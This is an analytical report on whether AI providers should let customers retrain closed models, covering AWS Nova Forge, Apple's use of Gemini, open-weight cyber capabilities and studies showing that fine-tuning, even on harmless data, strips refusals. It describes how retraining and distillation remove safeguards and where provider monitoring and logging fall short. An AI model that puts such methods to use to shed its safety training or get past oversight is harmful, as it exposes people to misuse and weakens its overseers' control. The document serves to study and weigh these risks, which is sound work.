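Rosa Català, a Reddit engineer who spoke at the same AWS event as Bhandarkar, gave different reasons for using Forge. General models were not trained on Reddit's data about how users, moderators and communities react to one another. Reddit has more than 100,000 communities with their own rules, too many to train a separate model for each. It already used small add-ons, which it calls shields, against spam, harassment and violent content, but collecting examples of a new kind of abuse and training another add-on could take days or weeks.

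Reddit first used supervised fine-tuning, moving from simple moderation decisions to harder ones, and compared the results with its own records of past decisions. Català reported that precision, the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, rose by 26 percentage points, and that recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught, rose by 16. Reddit then went back to a pretraining checkpoint and trained it on a mixture of Reddit's and Amazon's data. Català said this cut missed threats by 25%. Chris Slowe, Reddit's chief technology officer, says on AWS's sales page that the company is replacing several models with a single, more accurate one.

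The results are encouraging, but Català gave the improvements without the starting levels. A 16-point rise in recall could mean that Reddit now misses 24% of abuse instead of 40%, or 4% instead of 20%. Amazon's Rohit Prasad told CNBC that Reddit's model also beat large commercial models, but he gave no figures either. All of these claims come from Amazon or from a customer speaking on its behalf, and Reddit does not seem to have published a test that outsiders could repeat.

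Other evidence suggests that moderation needs less customisation than Reddit's case implies. AWS News' *Prompting Amazon Nova 2 for content moderation* (2026) reports that Nova 2 Lite, given only written instructions, averaged an F1 of 75.7% on three public moderation benchmarks, the highest of the models compared. An ordinary model can evidently read and label much abusive text without refusing. Reddit's experience better supports the claim that deep training teaches a model a community's norms than the claim that moderators need refusals removed.

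The case for removing refusals is stronger when the customer needs the model to write sensitive material. AWS's examples include a security team that wants a sample phishing email for staff training, and Bhandarkar mentioned security firms that simulate attacks. Both needs are legitimate, but the output is also more useful to a criminal than a label on a Reddit post.

### What AWS can see

The argument for hosting assumes that the provider will notice misuse. AWS could, because every prompt and answer passes through its machines, but it has promised customers that it will limit its monitoring. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* says that classifiers may scan requests and answers for harmful content and repeated violations, but that no human reviews the text and the service does not store it. For Nova 1 on Bedrock, AWS's *Responsible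 use* likewise promises that the service will not store or review prompts and answers.

An investigator at AWS would therefore have the classifiers' scores but not the conversations, unless the customer had kept its own records. If the scores suggest a violation, AWS may ask the customer to explain, and it may suspend access if the customer does not cooperate or comply. That process may work for a careless company, but it looks slow for a determined attacker, who can keep using the model while answering AWS's questions.

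AWS also sees only part of the training. The customer keeps its examples in its own storage, and the Responsible AI Toolkit does not include the kind of screening that Microsoft applied to GPT-4. When the customer scores answers in its own systems, AWS sees only the scores and the model's text. That text could still reveal a lot, since a long run that rewards a model for breaking into computers would produce plenty of suspicious material, but a person or a classifier would have to examine it.

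AWS chose most of these limits to protect its customers' privacy, and hosting does not require them. A provider could keep training transcripts for 30 days, let staff read flagged ones, and test every custom model before it goes live. A provider with a few dozen large customers paying six-figure fees could afford this. Some customers with confidential data would refuse these terms, and the provider would have to decide whether to lose them.

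### From Nova to the strongest closed models

Nova trails the strongest closed models by a wide margin. It had under 5% of the business market for language models in mid-2025, according to a Menlo Ventures survey that CNBC cited. Even Ergo, a newer and more capable model that Amazon released on December 1, 2026, scored 65.4% on Amazon's own software-engineering test, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% (Amazon, 2026). On a test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. Nova 2 Lite, a small model from a year earlier, is presumably further behind.

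OpenAI or Anthropic could build an equivalent of Forge, because managed storage, data mixing, outside classifiers and remote scoring work in much the same way whatever the model can do. But if AWS approves the wrong customer for relaxed security settings, that customer gets a small model that is willing to discuss malware. The same mistake with a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems could be far more serious, so even years without an incident at Forge would be little evidence that Anthropic could safely offer the same terms. A provider of such a model could copy Forge's hosting without offering the relaxed settings.

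Amazon also had more to gain than OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have the customers. Few developers chose Nova for the model itself, so opening up its training gave developers a reason to try it.

Nova's weakness does help the case for hosting in one respect. Forge customers report that a small model, once retrained, can beat a much stronger general one on their own tasks. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, says its version of Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code for its proprietary systems. Nimbus Therapeutics reports a lead of 20–50% over Claude Sonnet 4 at predicting molecular properties. Both are testimonials on AWS's sales page, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models. If the pattern holds, though, a provider could satisfy many of the companies that ask for deep customisation by offering it on smaller models, while keeping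 its most dangerous model closed to training.

Offering fine-tuning on the provider's own servers would not satisfy every outside company. Amazon released Ergo with open weights and said that customers had asked for the control that comes with running a model on their own hardware, which a hosted service cannot give them.

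## The case for giving a chosen partner the weights

A provider can give a customer that control over a closed model by handing over the weights. For most customers the risk would be hard to justify, because the provider could no longer switch the model off or update the classifiers around it. The case is much stronger for one large company that the provider knows well. Such a company has a reputation to lose, its own safety and security staff, and enough money to pay damages if it breaks the contract.

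Having only one partner also reduces the risk, because each extra customer adds another chance that someone produces a dangerous model. The provider can spend months inspecting and negotiating with one company, which it could never do with thousands.

### What Apple and Google have confirmed

The nearest real example is Apple's agreement with Google. In January 2026 the companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Gemini models and Google's cloud technology would be the basis for the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and Apple's other AI features. Their joint statement (Google, 2026) does not mention weights, fine-tuning or distillation. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* reports that the companies kept the financial and technical details private.

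The claim that Apple holds a copy of Gemini comes from a March report by The Information, which said that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini inside its own data centres. According to the report, this lets Apple make smaller models, including some that fit on its devices. The report cited one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. The Information had reported earlier that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini to answer the way Apple wants. "Complete access" probably means that Apple has the weights, but it could also mean that Apple can run a sealed copy without being able to inspect it.

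Apple confirmed part of this in June, when it presented five models it describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice-president for AI, said that four of them were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", which is distillation. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. This does not rule out a separate version of Gemini that Apple uses only for training.

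| Apple model | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, 3 billion weights | User's device | General on-device features |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, 20 billion weights | User's device, on Apple's most capable chips | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Everyday requests too hard for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Creating and editing images |
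| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use tools |

Apple has said less about where Cloud Pro came from. Subramanya called its quality similar to that of Google's frontier models. All five models started from what Apple calls a common initial foundation, but Apple has not said whether that was a Gemini checkpoint. There is therefore good evidence that Apple distils Gemini, but much weaker evidence that Google gave Apple the weights.

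### What Google can still do

If The Information is right, Google had the most control before the transfer. It could choose the checkpoint, finish the model's safety training and test the model. It could also demand security standards, prompt notice of incidents and a right to inspect Apple's work. Nobody outside the two companies seems to know which of these terms the contract includes.

Once Apple starts training, Google learns only what Apple reports. A company with its own copy of Gemini can collect the model's answers without sending Google the prompts, as it would have to through an ordinary account. Apple says it did its pretraining on cloud TPU chips, which Google designs, so some of the work probably took place on Google's machines. Google would still learn little from this, since cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' training data.

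Google has no role in serving the models that run on Apple's chips. It owns the machines that run Cloud Pro, but they use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the machine's owner while processing it. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps complete control of the software and that its devices trust only software it has cryptographically approved. Hosting gives a provider oversight only if it also controls the software, so Google can't add a classifier or keep a log even though Apple's strongest model runs in Google's data centres.

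Google could presumably still refuse to supply the machines, if the contract lets it. But that would cut off every Cloud Pro user, which makes it a poor response to a single case of misuse. It also wouldn't affect Apple's own servers, which InfoQ (2026) reports are still running in parallel.

Google has the least control over a distilled model that runs on a phone. The phone can process a request without contacting a server, so neither company sees it. Apple can replace a faulty model with a software update, but Google can only ask Apple to do so. Apple stores all of AFM 3 Core Advanced in the device's flash memory, so a skilled owner might be able to extract the weights and retrain them. The harm would probably be limited, because the model uses only one to four billion weights at a time and is presumably far weaker than Gemini.

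### Why nobody can review old conversations

Apple promises that its server system, Private Cloud Compute, never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. To enforce this, the system uses stateless computation, meaning a server keeps nothing from a request after answering it, and gives staff no privileged access that would let them look inside a running machine.

Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says that auditors and selected researchers got early access to the original system. Apple says it will publish all the software for the Google Cloud version, and it keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware involved. This makes the promise more credible than an ordinary privacy policy, though in June Apple was still phasing in the full protections on Google Cloud.

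The same design prevents Google from investigating misuse afterwards. If Google discovered that models derived from Gemini will explain a dangerous procedure when someone words the request in a certain way, it could search whatever logs it had kept on its own service to see who had asked. Apple has no logs to search, so a contractual right to audit them would be useless. Google could find out who had asked Apple's models only if Apple broke its promise to users or redesigned the system.

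Anthropic needed such records in 2026, when it discovered that traffic from its human-feedback contractors had run for eleven months without the classifiers that block biological misuse, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's risk report. Anthropic reviewed transcripts it had retained, which it could not have done under Apple's rules, and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

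Apple can still block a bad answer as the model produces it, using what it calls guardrail models, which can check a request and its answer without keeping either. Without stored records, though, they can't connect a series of harmless-looking requests made over several weeks. Apple may soon have some records from volunteers. In October, MacRumors reported that test software for Apple TV contained a setting that would let Apple collect users' interactions with Siri to improve its models. Those records could help Apple find ordinary faults, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to opt in.

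The lack of records also weakens the argument from reputation. A partner's reputation is good protection against visible failures, but much weaker against rare ones that are hard to trace. Everyone would know Apple was responsible if Siri insulted its users, but Apple's reputation would be safe if a model helped someone prepare a cyberattack and nobody could trace the help to the company.

### Theft from a second site

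A transfer gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from. If, for illustration, the provider has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year and the partner has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%. Most of that risk comes from the less secure partner. A thief is also not bound by the partner's contract and can remove any safeguards.

Even leading AI companies don't claim they can stop the most capable thieves. According to rud.is, Anthropic built its current protections to withstand criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that can exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers. It also expects the problem to grow as models run at more computing providers, some with weaker security than others.

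Anthropic's controls include two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how much data can leave its systems. A partner would need equally good controls, and the provider would have to make an exception to its own data limits to send the weights.

Apple is probably a better candidate than most companies. Its public documents on Private Cloud Compute describe how it protects user data, not Gemini's weights, but a system that keeps out Google's own administrators would probably slow down a thief too. It is unclear whether Apple gives the same protection to its training systems, where a copy of Gemini would most likely be stored.

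If a partner's copy of the weights is stolen, the provider can't cancel it as it could a stolen access key. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies that supplied Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which was within their reach for about two weeks. They got no weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

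### Safeguards lost in distillation

The other main objection is that a smaller model may learn Gemini's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warned in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks. Anthropic discussed the threat again in its August risk report. That report's definition of a distillation attack, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers only unauthorised copying that gets around Anthropic's controls and breaks its usage policy.

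Apple has Google's permission, so Anthropic's warning does not directly apply to it. Permitted distillation is also common. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer business customers tools for it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. A private deal between two companies fits neither description, so the industry's guidance is of little help in Apple's case.

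But permission does not prevent the loss of safeguards, which comes from the way distillation works. The smaller model, called the student, trains to minimise

the average over prompts x of D(teacher's answer to x, student's answer to x)

where D measures how different the two answers are. The student's developer chooses the prompts. If they all concern mathematics, code and calendars, the student learns how Gemini handles those subjects and never sees it refuse anything. The Frontier Model Forum says that models distilled for coding keep strong abilities while learning "little, if any" of the original's safety training.

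A partner with full access can probably copy more from a model than someone who copies it without permission. Providers usually hide a model's full chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to its answer, partly to make copying harder. Apple can train its smaller models on Gemini's reasoning as well as its answers, according to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation to build lightweight models*. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts of its own models and found that they gained clearly less skill at coding and cyberattacks when its defences had replaced some of the text with summaries. The results for biology were mixed. A model trained by a partner with full access may therefore inherit more dangerous ability than one trained on illicitly copied outputs.

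The best reply is that a partner can train safeguards into the copy and has good reasons to. It can include harmful requests among the prompts so that the student learns Gemini's refusals, then add safety training for its own product. Apple says it trains its models for safety in multiple languages, runs separate guardrail models for specific languages, and has people try to provoke bad answers, with native speakers refining the tests. Some of these safeguards may suit Siri's users better than Gemini's would.

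It is hard to judge how well Apple's safeguards work. Its June announcement gives scores for quality, such as a rise from 3.87 to 4.15 out of 5 for its synthetic voices, but no refusal rates or results from its safety tests. It also does not describe any tests of whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Apple promised more evaluations in a technical report later that summer. Google may have seen private results, but users and regulators have to trust that Apple's safeguards are as good as the ones Gemini had.

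That trust matters more for more capable models. A phone model with three billion weights can do little harm even if it is bad at refusing harmful requests. Cloud Pro, if it is close to Google's best models, needs safeguards nearly as strong as theirs.

Apple may not need Gemini's weights for most of this. Distillation can work with answers alone, and Google could generate those on its own servers, with the model's reasoning included if Google chose to share it. Google would then see Apple's prompts and keep the only copy of the model. Apple would lose some secrecy about its products and the freedom to retrain Gemini before distilling it. These commercial losses seem small compared with the risk of a second copy. Most application builders would be less able than Apple to protect one.

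## The case that open-weight models leave little to protect

The case for offering full-parameter access to closed models starts from the fact that any application builder can download a strong open-weight model, even though few will ever get a copy of Gemini. On this view, a provider that won't let customers retrain its closed model loses their business and prevents little harm, because a criminal who wants a model without safeguards can already make one from open weights.

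The claim about business is fairly well supported. The claim about harm is true only if open models are roughly as capable as closed ones, and in 2026 that depended heavily on which closed model the provider was considering.

### What builders did with open weights

Harvey, the legal software company, worked with OpenAI to build a custom case-law model, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal data. Lawyers who compared answers side by side preferred the custom model's to GPT-4's 97% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Harvey*. General models later overtook the custom model, and Harvey dropped it.

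In 2026 Harvey returned to model training with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Working with Fireworks AI, it used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments to produce a model called Tenet. Each assignment contains a short request from a fictional law-firm partner and a folder of client documents. Another AI model grades the work against a list of about 50 points that an expert would expect. The training used about 150 NVIDIA B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1 million at an illustrative price of $5 per chip-hour.

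Harvey reports that Tenet fully completes almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on the held-out part of its Legal Agent Benchmark, a gain of nine percentage points. Those figures imply that Kimi K3 fully completed about one task in ten and that Tenet still fails to fully complete about four in five. On a separate set of contract tasks, the gain was two points, or one task on a 50-task test. Harvey also trained a LoRA add-on rather than the whole model, so Tenet is evidence that builders want open weights, but not that they need to train all of them.

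Cursor, which makes a coding tool, changed every weight in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, to build its own Composer 2. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company first continued the pretraining on a large mixture made up mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its product. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at the command line, which Cursor considered comparable to the best models in March 2026. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base, so Cursor had apparently used about three times as much computing as Moonshot.

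Cursor also tested whether the extra pretraining was worth doing. It gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also scored higher after reinforcement learning. This is one of the better arguments for deep access, because an ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't offer extra pretraining.

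Cursor then ran short of computing power, which it said had held back its training. It arranged to use Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI. In July 2026 SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. SpaceX had by then agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and the purchase took effect on August 14, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

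Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. If Cursor had built Composer by retraining a GPT model on OpenAI's servers, it would presumably have lost Composer too, whereas OpenAI cannot shut off a model built on Kimi.

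Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database and the Reuters news agency, has published an unusually full account of how it trained a model. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes updating all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of more than 19 trillion. About a third came from the company's own documents, a third was synthetic text generated from them, and a third was general material to stop the model forgetting what it knew. The final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, by their estimate, and the whole project about $40 million.

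AWS would recommend that a customer with that much text start from an early checkpoint. Chen and colleagues instead started from the finished Qwen model to keep the abilities it had gained in post-training, but their tests show that the model lost some coding skill.

| Average score (%) | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
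| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| All tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

The overall gain brought Qwen close to Claude Opus 4.8, a strong closed model in mid-2026, though Anthropic has since released better ones. The row on political neutrality shows a drawback of starting from a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters had to retrain how Qwen handles contested political subjects before a news company could use it.

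### How much business a provider loses

These companies are the most likely to pay for full-parameter access to a closed model, and they spent their training budgets elsewhere. It is less clear that a closed provider could have won their business. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) explains in *How we built Thomson* that Thomson Reuters did not want to depend on another company's architecture and pricing, and wanted a model it could "own rather than rent". Hosted training would not have met those goals. Harvey had a custom closed model but gave it up.

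A provider that refuses loses the training contract and some of the usage, but it may keep the customer. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that Thomson's first use is in CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers, and that Thomson Reuters still relies on closed models, including Claude, for other features of that product.

Open weights also sometimes come with conditions. Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It later released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such terms matter to Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which can be sued, but they don't hinder criminals. They therefore make open models a slightly worse substitute for closed ones for legitimate customers, but no less useful for attacks.

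### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Retraining an open model to help with a biological weapon is very different from retraining it to draft contracts. OpenAI studied the dangerous kind of retraining in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how harmful the larger model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They retrained the model themselves, training one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

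For biology they used four main tests, which covered practical laboratory knowledge that scientists rarely write down, finding mistakes in written procedures, working out why an experiment had failed, and writing long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four more. For cybersecurity they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text, and five simulated computer networks that required more steps. They compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and in biology also with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

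Retraining reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and trailed it on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. Retraining hardly helped with cybersecurity, where every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

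OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below the "High" level at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but its method was stricter than the usual practice of checking how often an unmodified model refuses. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, which would probably have improved as well, so gpt-oss looked more dangerous by comparison than it was. Their training data was also fairly small, and a better-equipped attacker might have made the model more dangerous than the tests showed.

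OpenAI's reassuring answer about gpt-oss is now very weak evidence of what someone could do with an open model. In a later comparison by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting real flaws in web software, against 42.2 for gpt-oss and 65.6 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. On another test, Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5, still ahead of Kimi's 40.0, while GPT-5 scored 73.5. Open models have improved a great deal since that comparison.

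### The gap in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by finding the older closed model that each open model matches. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On a set of 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 465* that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that require many steps.

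When models are improving quickly, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together that same month, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest closed models. The table gives the scores on two of the tests, as Forkast and TechInformed reported them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
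|---|---|---|---|
| Developing working exploits | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Steps reached in a simulated network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The second row probably understates the difference. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, and because the attack ends with the theft of data, an attacker whose model stalls at step 17 may get nothing. Even so, the institutes judged Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network.

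Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Nobody had to retrain the model to get this help. A closed provider that refuses to allow fine-tuning therefore protects almost nobody from attacks that are within Kimi K3's ability.

The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with, and noted that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. These results don't show how useful the model's answers would be to someone making a weapon. AISI estimated the cybersecurity gap in months, but there seems to be no public estimate like it for biology, so a provider that assumed the two gaps were equal would be guessing.

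### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4. It had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

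That 33% is very close to the 32% that the two institutes gave Kimi K3 for developing exploits, so Moonshot may have used the same test. If it did, then about three months after the institutes found Kimi K3 far behind, even the trimmed model beats the average of the leading US models from July. Closed models have also improved since July, but a provider that relied on the July figures in December could badly overestimate how much protection its refusal gives.

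Teaching a model to refuse leaves the dangerous skill in its weights, and Wallace and colleagues showed that further training can remove the refusals without damaging the rest of the model. If the developer instead removes the relevant training material so that the model never learns the skill, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. Two open models that refuse equally often can therefore behave very differently after retraining.

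It is unclear how much of the lost 9.5 points an attacker could recover. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, it probably still has whatever the base learned about software flaws in pretraining. Moonshot's figures show that the model can reach 90.5% when its training includes the missing material. An attacker with good data might get close to that, while one who can only remove refusals would be left with the 81% version.

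OpenAI's experience suggests that leaving material out of training data can also do less than a developer hopes. The company roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in this way. Moonshot's cut had a measurable effect, but its model is still much better at hacking than the one it released in July.

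### Marginal risk

The argument from open weights is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a form of access adds to what people can already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm if the provider grants access − expected harm if it refuses

An attacker who cannot retrain a closed model can still do harm by retraining the best open one, or can try to get help from the unmodified closed model. A provider that refuses fine-tuning access therefore prevents only the harm beyond what those alternatives allow.

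An older closed model may offer a malicious customer very little that open models don't. GLM-5.2 already performed much like Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tests in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably well ahead of both at writing exploits. If Anthropic let customers retrain Opus 4.6 on its own servers, a would-be hacker would gain little over downloading Kimi, and Anthropic could monitor the work. The gap is larger for the newest closed models. In July, the leading US models scored 44 points above the best open model at developing exploits, so a customer who could use that ability for crime would have gained something no open model offered.

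A provider should compare its own model with an open-weight model such as Kimi after hostile retraining of both. Retraining only its own model would exaggerate the risk, and retraining only Kimi would understate it. The provider would also have to repeat the comparison for each dangerous ability, since an open model that has caught up in hacking may still be behind in biology.

A provider could adopt a rule of opening each model to full-parameter training once open-weight models match it on every dangerous ability. By AISI's estimate, the wait would be four to seven months for narrow cyber skills and longer for complex attacks. Hosted training suits this rule better than transferring the weights, because the provider can withdraw the service if its measurements prove wrong.

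However, the benefit of fine-tuning a closed model shrinks along with the risk. Once an open model is as good, Harvey or Cursor has less reason to pay for the closed one and accept its provider's terms. Some companies would still want the closed model. A bank might refuse to use a Chinese model, and another customer might want the provider's engineers or training data. But many builders ask for full-parameter access because they want to start from the best model available, which is also the one with the highest marginal risk.

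Marginal risk can also mislead when many developers rely on it. Suppose ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, yet together they have added 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that small increases do not add up to a dangerous level in open models unnoticed. The same problem arises when closed providers justify their access policies by pointing to the latest open release.

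Closed providers may also have some influence over the gap between their models and open ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to Forkast. If open models catch up partly by copying closed ones, their progress depends partly on what closed providers allow. Full-parameter access could speed up that progress, for instance if a customer removed a model's refusals and collected its answers to requests it used to refuse. A provider that treats current open models as a fixed baseline would miss this effect.

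## Does customer training undo safety training?

Most companies that want to retrain a closed model have no interest in removing its refusals. A law firm wants better contracts, and a bank wants better summaries of its reports. People who disagree about access disagree first about how this kind of honest training affects a model's safety. If the model keeps its refusals, a provider mainly has to keep out dishonest customers, but if it loses them, even a well-meaning customer's model could be unsafe.

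The question arises only for customers who start from a finished model, since a base model has no trained refusals to lose. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 harmful prompts to the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The base version gave harmful answers to 26% and the finished version to 14%. The gap would probably be wider if base models answered questions more reliably.

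### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights so as to minimise

−log p(customer's answer | customer's prompt), averaged over the customer's examples

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. No term in this formula concerns the requests that the model should refuse. If a change to the weights makes the customer's answers more likely, training keeps it, even if the same change makes the model more likely to explain how to rob a bank.

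Refusals seem especially vulnerable to customer training because they depend so much on how an answer begins. A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with "Step 1" usually goes on to help. Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes those opening tokens. Customers' examples hardly ever open with an apology, so after training on a few hundred of them the model is more likely to start answering straight away, even when it used to refuse the request.

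Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested how much the opening words of a model's answer affect whether the answer is harmful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 extra safety examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless ones. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 60% of a set of dangerous prompts. Forcing each answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced that to 2% without changing the weights. In a version trained on only 256 extra safety examples, the phrase helped less, reducing harmful answers from 86% to 35%.

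A retrained model also still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They fitted each probe to an original chat model and applied it unchanged to fine-tuned versions of that model, 138 in all. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request about as well as in the original model in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

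The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. Versions that had become less likely to refuse kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the two kinds of request, while versions whose refusals had held kept 87%. Training therefore seems to leave the model's recognition of harm intact but damage the step that turns it into a refusal. This would explain why a few safety examples can often restore refusals.

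Cao and colleagues are careful not to say that the change they measured causes the weaker refusals. Guo and colleagues have better evidence of a cause. They copied the internal state of the safe model's final layer, as it produces its first token, into the retrained model, and this restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones.

Choosing training examples carefully reduces the damage to safety training but leaves most of it. According to an earlier theory, the damage comes from a minority of unusual examples whose effect on the weights happens to resemble that of harmful data, and providers could filter these out. But when Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 examples that one method ranked least like harmful data, it still gave harmful answers to 53% of dangerous prompts, compared with 76% after training on 100 random examples. With a second ranking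 method, the figure was 67%.

### Tests on newer models

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning that year's chat models on commonly used, harmless datasets made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have since repeated the experiment on newer models and still find the effect.

Cao and colleagues tested eight open-weight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. In most runs, they trained a LoRA adapter on 1,600 examples from one of five datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions with answers), Code-Alpaca (programming tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They then gave each retrained model 288 harmful requests and used another AI model to judge whether it complied.

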